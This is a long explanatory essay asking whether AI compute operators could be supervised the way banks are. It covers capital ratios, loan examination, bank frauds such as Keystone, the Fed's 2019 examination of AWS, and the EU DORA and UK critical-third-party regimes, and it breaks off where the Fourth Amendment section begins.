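# Whether compute operators' risks can be examined like bank balance sheets

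## What is being compared?

A compute operator is a company that runs data centers full of AI chips, for paying customers or for itself. Researchers in AI policy have proposed that governments supervise these companies roughly as they supervise banks. The companies would have to keep records and identify their customers, and officials would check that they did. Bank examiners can use standard reports, the documents behind individual loans, and ratios that compare a bank's own money with its risks. A compute operator keeps accounts too, but much of the danger that worries the proposals' supporters comes from what customers do with the machines, which the operator may be unable to see.

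### The bank

A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. Depositors can ask for their money back at short notice, while borrowers repay over years and some never do. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, lends to banks that run short of cash. Because this protection exposes taxpayers to losses and may tempt banks to take bigger risks, the government also restricts what banks may do and sends examiners to inspect their records, systems and premises, as Perkins (2020) explains in *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. Examiners must carry out a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks that meet certain conditions. Federal officials examine few other American companies to see whether they are safely profitable.

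A bank's balance sheet lists what the bank owns (assets such as loans, bonds and buildings) and what it owes (liabilities such as deposits and borrowed money). Capital is the difference between the two, and it belongs to the bank's owners. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount, so the owners take the loss before any depositor does.

Suppose a bank has $100m of assets and owes $95m, which leaves $5m of capital. Whether $5m is enough depends on how risky the assets are. A loan to a restaurant is riskier than a US government bond, which will almost certainly pay out, so regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets. Under the international standard published by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank multiplies the value of each holding by its risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted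 assets.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government bonds | $40m | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $30m | 50% | $15m |
| Business loans | $30m | 100% | $30m |
| Total | $100m | | $45m |

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, here $5m over $45m, or 11.1%. US rules set the minimum at 8% and count a bank as "well capitalized" from 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). The rules also set a separate minimum for each grade of capital, and this bank meets all of them if its whole $5m is common equity, the grade that absorbs losses best. A risk weight is the share of an asset that counts toward the risk-weighted total, not the share that the bank must cover with capital. At the 8% minimum, the bank needs $1.2m of capital for its $30m of mortgages, $2.4m for its business loans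 and none for its bonds.

If the bank sells $30m of its bonds and lends the proceeds to businesses, its risk-weighted assets rise to $75m and its ratio falls to 6.7%, even though its total assets and its $5m of capital haven't changed. The bank is now undercapitalized. It may not pay dividends, it has 45 days to send regulators a plan for restoring its capital, and it may grow only as far as an approved plan allows. The leverage ratio, a cruder measure that divides capital by total assets without any weights, would be 5% both before and after the switch.

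The weights are regulators' estimates, and regulators revise them. In *Regulatory Capital Rules* (March 2026), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks) proposed new weights for most banks. The Congressional Research Service reports that the weight on corporate loans would drop from 100% to 95%, while the weight on a mortgage would depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The change for corporate loans alone would raise the example bank's ratio from 11.1% to 11.5%, even though its borrowers would be no less likely to default.

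Call reports and loan files connect a ratio like this to actual borrowers. Every insured US bank files a call report each quarter, following FDIC instructions. The FFIEC, the council through which federal bank regulators agree on common standards, issues the form, *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for a Bank with Domestic Offices*. It has a balance sheet, an income statement and supporting schedules. The bank also sorts its assets by risk weight for the report. The report combines business loans into a single figure, but each loan has its own file with the contract, the borrower's finances, the collateral and the payment record.

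An examiner can open those files. Suppose the examiner concludes from them that borrowers will never repay $2m of the business loans, and the bank has to write that amount off. Capital falls to $3m, risk-weighted assets to $43m and the ratio to 7.0%, below the minimum. Bank figures are less certain than this arithmetic makes them look, but an examiner can at least trace the ratio back to individual borrowers, using records the bank holds at every step. The bank has those records for its own use, because it had to know something about the restaurant before deciding whether to lend.

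### The compute operator

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a great many simple calculations in parallel, mostly multiplications and additions. One computer usually contains several. A cluster is a group of such computers connected by a fast network, and a data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. A workload is a computing job that these computers run.

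The two workloads that matter most here are training and inference. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, which for the most advanced models can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. In inference, a finished model performs tasks such as answering questions. A single answer takes little computation, but a popular model runs in many copies at once. Related workloads include design experiments and fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The same cluster can train one very large model this month and several small ones the next, or spend both months on inference, and the customer's bill might be about the same.

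*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the information available to operators into layers, based on interviews with operators and the privacy policies of large and small ones. Operators already hold customers' names, addresses and payment details, although a customer can fake many of these. They also know which machines a customer rented and for how many hours, because they bill for them, and this information is very hard to falsify. Their telemetry, meaning measurements of how the machines are running, routinely covers power draw and network traffic across a cluster. Some operators also record how hard each chip is working. The bottom layer is the customer's code and data, which operators typically do not inspect or retain.

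That description fits a company that owns the machines and rents them out. Under other arrangements, the operator can see more or much less.

| Operator | Whose machines? | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure | Its own | Customer details, machines and hours rented, power draw, network traffic, sometimes chip use | Customers' code, data and models |
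| Specialist AI cloud, such as CoreWeave or Lambda | Its own | Much the same, though less of chip use where customers control the whole machine | Customers' code, data and models |
| Landlord that rents out space and power | The tenant's | The lease, the tenant's power draw, who enters the building | What the chips are doing, and who the tenant's own customers are |
| AI developer running its own machines, such as Meta | Its own | Its own code, data, models and telemetry | What outside users of its models intend |

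A single data center can involve several of these companies. A landlord may own the building and a specialist cloud company may own the chips, while an AI developer rents the cluster and sells access to its model to other businesses. An examiner would learn quite different things depending on whose records were open to inspection. The developer's records would contain the most information about the computing work done there, and the landlord's very little, but the developer also has the strongest reason to present that work favorably.

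For the two kinds of cloud company, the limit on viewing customer data is partly contractual. Heim and colleagues write that terms of service usually bar operators from looking at the data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. Confidential computing can add a technical barrier by using hardware to keep code and data unreadable to the operator while in use.

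A cloud company's billing records and telemetry are a fair match for parts of a bank's call report, since they are regular, numerical, and useful to the company for its own purposes. The first difference is that a cloud company can run its business without anything like a loan file. The nearest equivalent would be a record of what the customer was doing and why, but the company can supply 10,000 chips without knowing what they are for, as long as it knows the customer will pay.

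### Four different risks

"Compute risk" can mean at least four things, and an examiner would need different evidence for each.

The operator may go bankrupt. It might borrow heavily to buy chips, count on rent from a few big customers to repay the debt, and then lose one of those customers. Its lenders and shareholders would bear most of the loss, and its customers would have to find other machines. This is the closest of the four risks to the one a capital ratio measures, and it can be judged from familiar evidence about debts, contracts and cash. But unlike bank depositors, who have lent the bank money they can lose, cloud customers have mostly bought a service.

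A company with excellent finances can still suffer an outage if its power or cooling fails or an engineer installs a faulty update, and then everyone whose work depends on its machines stops too. Outages already concern bank regulators because banks rent cloud services and, as Perkins notes, the regulators' authority extends to companies that do certain work for banks under contract.

Another risk is that someone breaks in and steals a model or the data used to train it. The operator typically guards the building, hardware and network, while the customer decides who may log in and protects its own data, so an examiner who inspected only the operator would miss the customer's security measures. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful operator and a careful customer together could probably keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

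Finally, customers may use the machines to cause harm, for example by training a dangerous model or running an AI system that spreads from computer to computer like a worm. The victims may have no connection to the operator. If the customer pays every invoice on time, the operator's balance sheet need not change.

One of these risks can lead to another. A thief who steals a model may misuse it, and a long enough outage could ruin an operator. But handling one risk well is weak evidence that an operator handles the rest well, and measures against one can make another harder to control. For example, encryption that keeps out thieves also prevents anyone from checking for misuse.

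The banking counterpart of misuse is money laundering, not the bad loan. A launderer can be a profitable customer who pays on time, and the harm falls outside the bank. Perkins describes how supervisors address this by examining the bank's internal controls, policies, procedures and computer systems. They don't use capital ratios for this. A comparison with bank examination could therefore refer to checking whether a bank can survive its losses or to checking whether it knows whom it is serving.

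### Where the proposal comes from

The case for treating compute operators as supervised intermediaries originated largely with Heim and colleagues, who drew mainly on the second comparison. They worried that governments had begun to write rules for advanced AI with little means of checking whether anyone followed them. Governments depended heavily on reports from AI companies, which had growing reasons to obscure the facts. But advanced AI needs a lot of computation, and few operators can supply it, far fewer than there are banks. Each operator typically serves several AI companies and can identify the biggest users by scale alone, so ordinary customers would not be scrutinized. Governments already rely on private companies in this way when they require airlines to check passengers' identities or banks to watch for illicit money.

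The paper gives operators four jobs: securing the machines, keeping records of who uses them, verifying what customers report, and cutting off customers who break the rules. In one example, a developer has to notify the government before training any model above a certain size. The developer tells the operator that it is training several smaller models instead. The operator compares that statement with how the developer is actually using the machines and flags any mismatch for investigation.

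Others had already proposed parts of this. In 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks, in which a company finds out who its customers are, who owns them and why they want the service. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was meant to make companies report very large computing clusters, and US operators report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

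Heim and colleagues accept that someone must check on the operators that check on others. They suggest spot checks, more government staff and possibly licenses for operators. They are most concerned about operators and AI developers that are the same firm or close partners, because both then gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report. For the longer term, they raise the possibility of "prudential regulations", the term bank regulators use for rules that keep a bank sound. But the rules they describe would keep operators independent of their customers, protect advanced AI and make access to it fair, and they do not mention capital.

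## How do examiners check a bank's figures, and how far can they trust them?

The example bank's capital ratio depends on many judgments about whether borrowers will repay their loans. Examiners test those judgments by choosing some of the loans, reading their files and grading each one themselves.

### From one loan to the capital ratio

Suppose the bank's $30m of business loans includes $600,000 lent to a restaurant, with the building and kitchen equipment as collateral. An examiner may never open that file. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), the current handbook for examining loans at national banks, does not require examiners to review any particular share of the portfolio, so they choose which loans to check. The OCC's suggestions include large new loans, loans the bank bought, loans to the bank's insiders, loans near the limit of what an officer may approve,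 and loans whose grade the bank has recently raised. The largest loans aren't always the best choice, because examiners may have read those files on earlier visits.

A sample chosen this way helps examiners find problems but is a poor guide to how common they are. In an example from the OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a bank has 100 troubled business loans and still counts the interest due on them as income. Examiners suspect that it should have stopped doing so for some of them. They check all four loans in the two riskiest groups and ten from each of two larger groups, and find errors in all four of the riskiest and one of the other twenty. They may report five errors in 24 loans, but they may not infer that about a fifth of the 100 are wrong, because they deliberately favored the riskiest loans. To estimate the error rate for the whole group, they would have to pick loans at random.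 Random sampling is better suited to thousands of similar accounts, such as credit cards, than to business loans that differ from one another.

If the restaurant's loan is in the sample, the examiner reads the contract to see how much the bank has committed to lend and on what terms. The restaurant's accounts show whether it earns enough to make its payments, and the file should also contain a valuation of the collateral and a record of payments so far. The OCC's *Rating Credit Risk* (2001), which the OCC still listed among its guidance in July 2026, puts the borrower's cash first and gives collateral more weight as that cash weakens.

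A loan's grade can fall before the borrower misses a payment. Suppose the restaurant has made every payment so far, but its business is declining and it will probably earn only $80,000 next year to cover $100,000 of payments. The OCC wants the grade lowered now, while the risk is rising, rather than after the first missed payment. Examiners look at least 12 months ahead, then grade the loan on a scale that all the federal bank regulators share.

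| Grade | Meaning | Consequence for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | None of the weaknesses below | None |
| Special mention | A potential weakness that could hurt repayment later | Managers should watch the loan closely |
| Substandard | A well-defined weakness, and a distinct possibility of some loss if nobody corrects it | Closer supervision; the bank stops counting interest as income if full repayment is in doubt |
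| Doubtful | Full repayment is highly improbable, but a pending event such as a merger or refinancing may still help | The bank must stop counting interest as income |
| Loss | Uncollectible, even if the bank may recover a little eventually | The bank writes the amount off |

The restaurant's loan would probably be substandard at this point. Suppose the restaurant closes the following year and stops paying. The bank can sell the building and equipment, which are worth somewhere between $350,000 and $450,000. The examiner then splits the loan. The first $350,000 is substandard, because even the low valuation covers it. The next $100,000 is doubtful, and the last $150,000 is a loss.

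Writing off $150,000 lowers the bank's capital from $5m to $4.85m and its risk-weighted assets from $45m to $44.85m, so the capital ratio falls from 11.1% to 10.8%. This assumes the bank had set nothing aside for the loss. Real banks keep an allowance for expected losses, which absorbs write-offs first, and then top it up out of earnings. About thirteen losses of this size would total $2m, the amount that cut the ratio to 7.0% in the earlier example. The bank would reach the 8% minimum sooner, after losing about $1.5m, or only 5% of its business loans. Because capital is small compared with lending, a modest error in judging the loans produces a large error in the ratio.

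The bank's staff have already graded the same loans, and the examiner compares the two sets of grades. If more than about 5% of the sampled loans have the wrong grade, or 3% by dollar amount, the examiner must find out why and decide whether to read more files. The OCC warns that loan officers can easily grade a loan a step or more too high. They know the borrower personally, their pay often depends on making loans, and some have only lent when the economy was doing well.

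### Why the method works at all

Examiners can do this with banks, though not with just any business, partly because US banks follow common accounting rules. An examiner who has learned to read one bank's records can read another's. Examiners can also test the grades against what happened later, since loans with worse grades should default more often. Banks needed time to collect enough data for this. In 2001 the OCC described a lack of data as one of the biggest obstacles to statistical models of business lending, because most banks had only begun to build the necessary databases after the heavy losses of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Rating agencies had longer records, but mainly for companies large enough to sell bonds. Banks have now had another quarter of a century to collect data on defaults, including those of the 2008 crisis.

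Loans are also easier to check because they last. If the restaurant borrows for seven years, an examiner who arrives in the second year finds the same debt, the same building and perhaps the same loan officer. By contrast, a job on a cluster of AI chips may finish in an afternoon, and an examiner who arrives a month later will have only whatever records someone kept.

US law also allows examiners to look into all of a national bank's affairs, so a bank cannot withhold a loan file by arguing that the borrower's business is private. Many of the facts in the file are known outside the bank. The restaurant knows what it owes, and public land records show whether the bank has a claim on the building.

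The OCC has a procedure for checking a bank's loan records with outsiders. Examiners select loans from the bank's list and mail each borrower a form showing the original amount, interest rate, current balance and a description of the collateral. They send a second request to anyone who does not reply and follow up on every discrepancy. If another company collects the payments on a loan, they check with that company. They also check whether the signed contracts appear genuine, and they write to anyone who holds collateral for the bank.

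However, examiners generally do none of this unless they have serious concerns about the bank's safety that its own controls don't resolve. In a typical examination, they spend most of their effort deciding whether the restaurant will repay, and rely on the bank's records and controls for the more basic question of whether the loan exists and belongs to the bank.

### The loans Keystone had already sold

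First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, is the standard example of the danger of that reliance. It securitized loans, which means it bundled them and sold investors the right to the borrowers' payments. After such a sale, the loans no longer belong to the bank, and it must take them off its balance sheet. The borrowers may not notice the sale, because a company called a servicer keeps collecting their payments and passes the money to the new owners.

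In 1999 OCC examiners asked Keystone's loan servicers to confirm the bank's figures and discovered that it was still reporting $515m of loans it had securitized and sold (OCC, 1999). Those loans made up nearly half of the roughly $1.1bn in total assets that Keystone had reported. Regulators had classed the bank as adequately capitalized, but without the $515m it was "critically undercapitalized", the lowest of the five legal categories. The OCC closed it that September. *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (Treasury Office of Inspector General, 2004), which summarizes the office's reviews of seven costly failures, put the estimated loss to the deposit insurance fund at $651m.

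Reading loan files would have been a poor way to catch this, because the loans had been made to real borrowers. An examiner could have graded a hundred of them correctly and still overstated what the bank owned. The servicers could expose the problem because they kept separate records, for their own use, of who owned the loans they were collecting on.

Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone* describes court filings in which investigators alleged that the bank's executives embezzled millions and forged documents and board minutes to deceive regulators and auditors. The investigators concluded that Keystone had been insolvent for nearly three years before it closed.

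The outside audit did not stop it either. The OCC later fined the auditor, Grant Thornton, $300,000 and alleged that the firm had ignored written evidence that nearly a quarter of the bank's assets could not be accounted for, according to CFO's *Bank Regulator Fines Grant Thornton $300K* (2006). Grant Thornton contested the fine, and a federal appeals court overturned it in 2008. Whoever was at fault, the audited accounts were wrong, and examiners had relied on them.

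The inspector general made that criticism in the official inquiry, Treasury OIG's *Material loss review of the First National Bank of Keystone* (2000). As American Banker's *Treasury* reported at the time, the inquiry found that examiners may have placed too much emphasis on the bank's audited statements, and that the OCC's examination procedures may not be enough to detect fraud. The Treasury OIG's 2004 summary also listed Keystone among the banks where examiners had failed to look into warning signs. The OCC had taken enforcement action against Keystone before the bank failed, but the bank's apparent profits, which were among the figures that needed checking, slowed the OCC's response.

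This problem continued after the 1990s. Regulators closed Washington Federal Bank for Savings, a Chicago lender, in December 2017 after employees including its president had committed loan fraud. The failure was expected to cost the insurance fund $82.6m. American Banker's *OCC's lax oversight compounded costs of thrift failure, IG says* reports that the inspector general thought examiners might have uncovered the fraud sooner if they had acted faster.

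Pulaski Savings Bank, also in Chicago, failed in January 2025 with the opposite defect in its books. Banking Dive reports that at least $20.7m of customers' deposits were missing from its main record system, so the bank owed far more than it appeared to. To find this, someone would have had to check what depositors believed they had in the bank, because even confirming every loan would not have revealed it. The estimated loss was about $28m, or 62% of the bank's assets, compared with an average of 17% for other bank failures over the previous five years.

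Inspectors general investigate banks that have failed, so these cases can't show how often examiners miss a false entry at a bank that survives. But at Keystone, the evidence that eventually counted was a record the bank's managers did not control, and examiners had to go outside the bank to get it.

### Honest banks, different figures

A capital ratio can be uncertain even without fraud. The example bank uses risk weights set by regulators, so two banks like it would apply the same percentage to the same business loan. But international standards have also let many large banks estimate some weights with their own models, if a supervisor approves. The model estimates how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose, and a formula turns those estimates into a risk weight.

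For *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* (2013), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international banking standards, asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of lending to the same set of governments, banks and big companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but agreed much less on how risky each one was. These differences could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although for most of the banks the effect was within one point.

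A difference of two percentage points matters a great deal on this scale. By the US thresholds, a bank at 8% is at the legal minimum and one at 12% is comfortably "well capitalized", and in the extreme cases much of that gap could come from the models. The committee also examined the banks' actual portfolios, where it attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. The weights therefore do carry information about risk. But an examiner who checked only a bank's arithmetic would not be testing the risk weights, which are the part in dispute.

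The choice of accounting treatment can matter even more. Superior Bank, an Illinois savings institution that failed in 2001, had securitized loans and kept a share of the future payments. The value of that share couldn't be observed because it depended on how many borrowers would pay over the following years. The Treasury OIG found that Superior had misapplied the accounting standard and overstated both its earnings and its capital. When Superior had to correct the valuation, it couldn't recover from the loss of capital. Its failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $436m. NextBank in Arizona, another failed bank in the OIG's review, had recorded some expenses as assets.

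The Basel exercise and Superior both concern estimates of the future, where outside confirmation helps less than it did at Keystone. A servicer can confirm who owns a loan today, but not what share of borrowers will default by 2031. Examiners can compare past forecasts with what happened, but there is little to compare for the kind of borrower the Basel Committee's banks disagreed about, such as governments and the largest companies, because these borrowers hardly ever default.

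### Old findings and flattering dates

Even a correct grade can go out of date before the next examination, which may come 12 or 18 months later. The restaurant that deserved a substandard grade at one examination had closed by the next. The Treasury OIG wrote in its review of seven failures that it was "not uncommon" for a bank to receive a satisfactory overall rating at one examination and be on the verge of insolvency at the next. Some of those ratings were probably wrong when examiners gave them, but others may have been right until risky loans went bad.

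Two older American studies estimated how quickly examiners' findings lose their value. *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998) compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used only the figures in banks' regular reports. Once a rating was more than about six months old, the model usually predicted bank failures better. *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (Hirtle and Lopez, 1999) found that a rating continued to add information to the public data for roughly one and a half to three years.

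These results are compatible. An examiner learns things on site that never appear in a quarterly report, such as whether the managers are competent, and some of those things change slowly. But last month's figures would often be a better guide than last year's examination. The figures themselves depend partly on examinations, since examiners are among the people who force banks to recognize losses. Both studies also used data from around 1990, when many American banks were failing. With few failures to predict, it would be harder to tell which source was better.

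Even fresh figures can mislead when everyone knows in advance which day they will describe. Most of the balance sheet in a call report describes the last day of the quarter. Suppose the example bank sells $10m of its business loans on June 28, holds the proceeds as cash, which has a risk weight of zero, and buys similar loans on July 2. Its risk-weighted assets on June 30 are $35m instead of $45m, and its capital ratio is 14.3% instead of 11.1%. Every figure it reports is true, but the bank was riskier for nearly all of the quarter than its report suggests. This practice is called window dressing.

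Large banks have done something similar on a scale visible in market-wide data. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) used confidential data on repos, which are short-term loans of cash secured by bonds. It found that banks from outside the United States cut their borrowing in one major US repo market by an average of $170bn at the end of each quarter, then raised it again soon afterwards. Many of these banks had to report their leverage ratio as it stood on the quarter's final day. US banks had much less to gain from reducing their assets for one night, because their leverage ratio uses average assets over the quarter.

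Averaging is a fairly easy remedy for window dressing if the bank has to record daily figures anyway. But it doesn't help with the risk-weighted ratio, which US banks still calculate from quarter-end amounts. An examiner who suspects window dressing in that ratio can search the daily ledger for assets that leave just before the reporting date and return just after it. This check also depends on records kept between reporting dates.

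### Fewer routine checks since 2025

US bank supervision is moving toward giving examiners more discretion and fewer mandatory tasks. On January 1, 2026, the OCC dropped its non-statutory examination requirements for community banks. The new approach relies more on quarterly monitoring and information that banks provide, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. Examiners still conduct the full examinations required by law.

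In June 2026 the OCC also replaced its 1998 handbook on loan portfolios with the one described above. *Credit Risk* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, tells examiners to choose any additional procedures according to risk and to concentrate on dangers that could materially harm a bank's finances. The OCC still expects them to test some transactions in low-risk areas from time to time, but doesn't prescribe how or how often. Examiners may also rely on a bank's internal audit and its own loan reviewers if they have reason to think those reviewers are dependable.

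In April 2026, the federal bank regulators also adopted a rule that ends examination for reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will damage a bank. The OCC (2026) described the rule when it removed the term from its guidance. Examiners can no longer cite reputation risk to criticize a bank over a customer who pays on time but whose conduct is scandalous. The rule doesn't change how an examiner grades the restaurant.

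Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC from 2021 to early 2025, makes a reasonable case for examiners doing less by rote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research center in London. He writes that a single examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, and that they spend much of that time requesting information and redrafting reports. He adds that large banks are growing faster than the teams that supervise them. Hsu would automate the checking of documents and routine requirements, monitor medium risks continuously through the bank's own risk reports and internal audits, and save full examinations for the most serious matters.

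That would probably catch more of the ordinary problems, and earlier, than an annual visit does. It would help less against a bank like Keystone. Software can detect figures that contradict one another or depart from a trend, but a bank that keeps a sold loan on its books can keep reporting the balance and interest consistently. Someone still has to notice that the profits look too good and write to the servicer.

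## What do bank regulators already examine at cloud companies, and what may they see?

In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to examine Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, because banks store data and run software on its machines. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, described the visit as the first formal examination of a cloud provider.

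The Wall Street Journal revealed the visit that August, and almost everything publicly known about it comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. The examiners concentrated on whether Amazon could keep its services running when something failed and recover data from backups afterwards. They could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away, according to Singh's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway*. The Daily Beast's *Federal Reserve Examined Amazon Facility in Virginia* adds that an Amazon employee chaperoned them while they read.

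Officials later asked for more documents, and Amazon objected. According to Banking Dive, it wanted to know how the regulator would store and use the data, who would have access and for how long. The questions were fair because a description of how a cloud company protects its systems would help anyone planning to attack them. But a national bank can't set terms like these before an examiner reviews its loan files.

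Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee named Paige Thompson got into data that Capital One, a large bank, kept on Amazon's machines. Singh places the breach between March 12 and July 17, 2019. It exposed the personal data of 106 million people who had applied for credit cards. The examiners who visited Amazon also regulated Capital One and seem not to have known about the theft, according to the Journal's story as quoted in American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. The Federal Reserve learned of it only a few days before prosecutors charged Thompson in July.

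The examiners were probably less at fault than this suggests, because they were checking whether Amazon's systems would survive a failure, and a backup system can work perfectly while a thief copies the data. Capital One didn't know about the theft either until an outsider tipped it off in July. Prosecutors said that Thompson got in through a misconfigured firewall, and configuring it was Capital One's job. The OCC fined the bank $80m in 2020 for how it had managed its move to the cloud. An examiner would have been more likely to find the flaw by inspecting Capital One's settings than Amazon's building.

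The visit shows that American examiners can enter a cloud company and read its internal documents, and that the company had considerable say in how they did it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the examiners tried to inspect customers' workloads, so the visit doesn't show whether they could have.

It isn't clear how routine such examinations have become. After the visit, Federal Reserve official Arthur Lindo said that more would follow and that the Fed was hiring staff for them. But in November 2019 the Fed was still considering whether to begin examining companies that store banks' data, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. The OCC (2026) reports that it examines certain services that outside companies provide to banks, often jointly with other agencies.

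### The bank's share of the machines

The examiners' authority came from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, when a bank has another company perform certain services, the bank's regulator may examine that work as fully as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must also tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days.

Congress had in mind companies that calculated interest, prepared checks and mailed statements, but the Act also covers data processing. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* explains that regulators' authority under the Act doesn't extend to a provider's services for customers the Act doesn't cover, or to the provider more generally.

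Suppose an operator has 20,000 AI chips in one building. A bank rents 200 of them to detect card fraud, and an AI developer rents 15,000 to train a model. An examiner may look into how the operator delivers the bank's service, which depends on the building's power, cooling, backups and guards. The developer depends on the same things, so the examiner would learn a fair amount about how well the operator protects the developer's model. But training that model isn't a service to the bank, so the Act gives the examiner no right to ask about it. If the bank left and the operator had no other bank customers, the Act would give the examiner no basis for examining the operator.

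According to the U.S. Treasury, regulators decide case by case whether to examine a service covered by the Act, considering how critical it is, how many banks use it and how much risk it poses to them. Each examination produces a report, and the provider's bank customers can see part of it. Since 2022, providers have also had to notify those banks of any computer-security incident that seriously disrupts, or is likely to seriously disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more.

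Most other federal financial regulators have no comparable power. The agency that supervises credit unions had one to deal with the Y2K computer bug, but it expired in 2001. Regulators without such a power can sometimes rely on a clause in the contract between a financial firm and its provider, though some told the Treasury that this may work less well than a law.

Officials and legislators already considered the Act too weak in 2019. Jelena McWilliams, then chair of the FDIC, said her agency had "limited ability" to examine outside providers. Two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, made a similar complaint in a letter described by CFO Dive. They pointed out that Bank of America planned to run 80% of its technology workload in the cloud, so an outage at Microsoft could halt most of the bank's operations. But they were worried about outages, and strengthening the Act wouldn't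 necessarily let anyone ask what an AI developer was training.

### The European and British lists

The European Union has since passed a law that deals directly with technology providers, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It covers financial firms' use of technology and lets the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate certain providers as critical. They consider how many financial firms depend on a provider, how important the work is and how easily the firms could switch. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

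For each provider, one of the three authorities leads the oversight, with a team that includes staff from national regulators. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide to the process, describes four ways these teams can get information, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Tool | What the overseers do |
| --- | --- |
| Ongoing monitoring | Collect information periodically and talk to the provider about outages, new threats and other developments |
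| Request for information | Ask about a particular matter, either informally or through a binding decision |
| General investigation | Study one area of risk in depth, question the people involved and ask for documents or data |
| Inspection | Look into the same kinds of matters more intrusively, with a right to request records, data and all other relevant documents |

The overseers then send the provider recommendations. Under DORA, the provider has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. Overseers can impose daily penalties on a provider that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but they can't fine it for rejecting their recommendations. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to temporarily stop using the service.

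When the documents concern a financial firm, an inspector with a right to all relevant ones is in a much stronger position than the Fed's examiners were in Virginia. But the guide excludes matters related to services for other customers. In the example above, a European inspector could ask for everything relevant to the bank's 200 chips, but would have no more right than an American one to ask what the other 15,000 were being used for.

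An EU team can inspect a site outside the Union only if the company consents and the local authorities don't object, so either Amazon or the US authorities could block a visit to an Amazon data center in Virginia. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries.

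The United Kingdom named its first "critical third parties" in July 2026, the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle serve the British market. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The regulators can gather information and make rules for these companies. They can also ask for a "section 166" report, a review that collects information from inside a company (Claims Journal, 2024).

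Britain draws the same boundary as the EU. Oversight is limited to the resilience of services for UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The UK government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, explicitly excludes the companies' "wider operations".

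Outsiders can't yet judge how well this oversight works. *DORA oversight*, the European Banking Authority's public page on the EU regime, gives the rules and procedures but no examination results. By December 2026, the British regulators had been overseeing their four companies for less than five months. In the United States, the agencies share only part of an examination report, and they share it with the provider's bank customers, not the public.

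### AI developers may be next

European regulators met in Paris on December 2, 2026, to discuss DORA. They indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify as critical providers in future, according to Business Quarter and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The regulators gave no timetable, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list of critical providers.

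A company can apply for designation without waiting for regulators to choose it. It must pay €50,000 and show that it meets the criteria, and the authorities must answer within six months. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI companies as finance comes to depend on them, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

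Unlike a cloud company, a developer knows what it is training, but DORA would still limit examiners to the developer's services for financial firms. If a bank used the developer's chatbot to answer customers, examiners could ask what would happen if the chatbot failed, or who could read the bank's data. They would have no general right to ask whether the developer's next model, still in training, was dangerous, because it would not yet be a service to anyone. They might learn about that model indirectly, for instance if the developer planned to retire the one the bank was using.

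### Why a borrower can't close the loan file

Legislators could extend these laws to every large workload. In the United States, the extended laws would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant.

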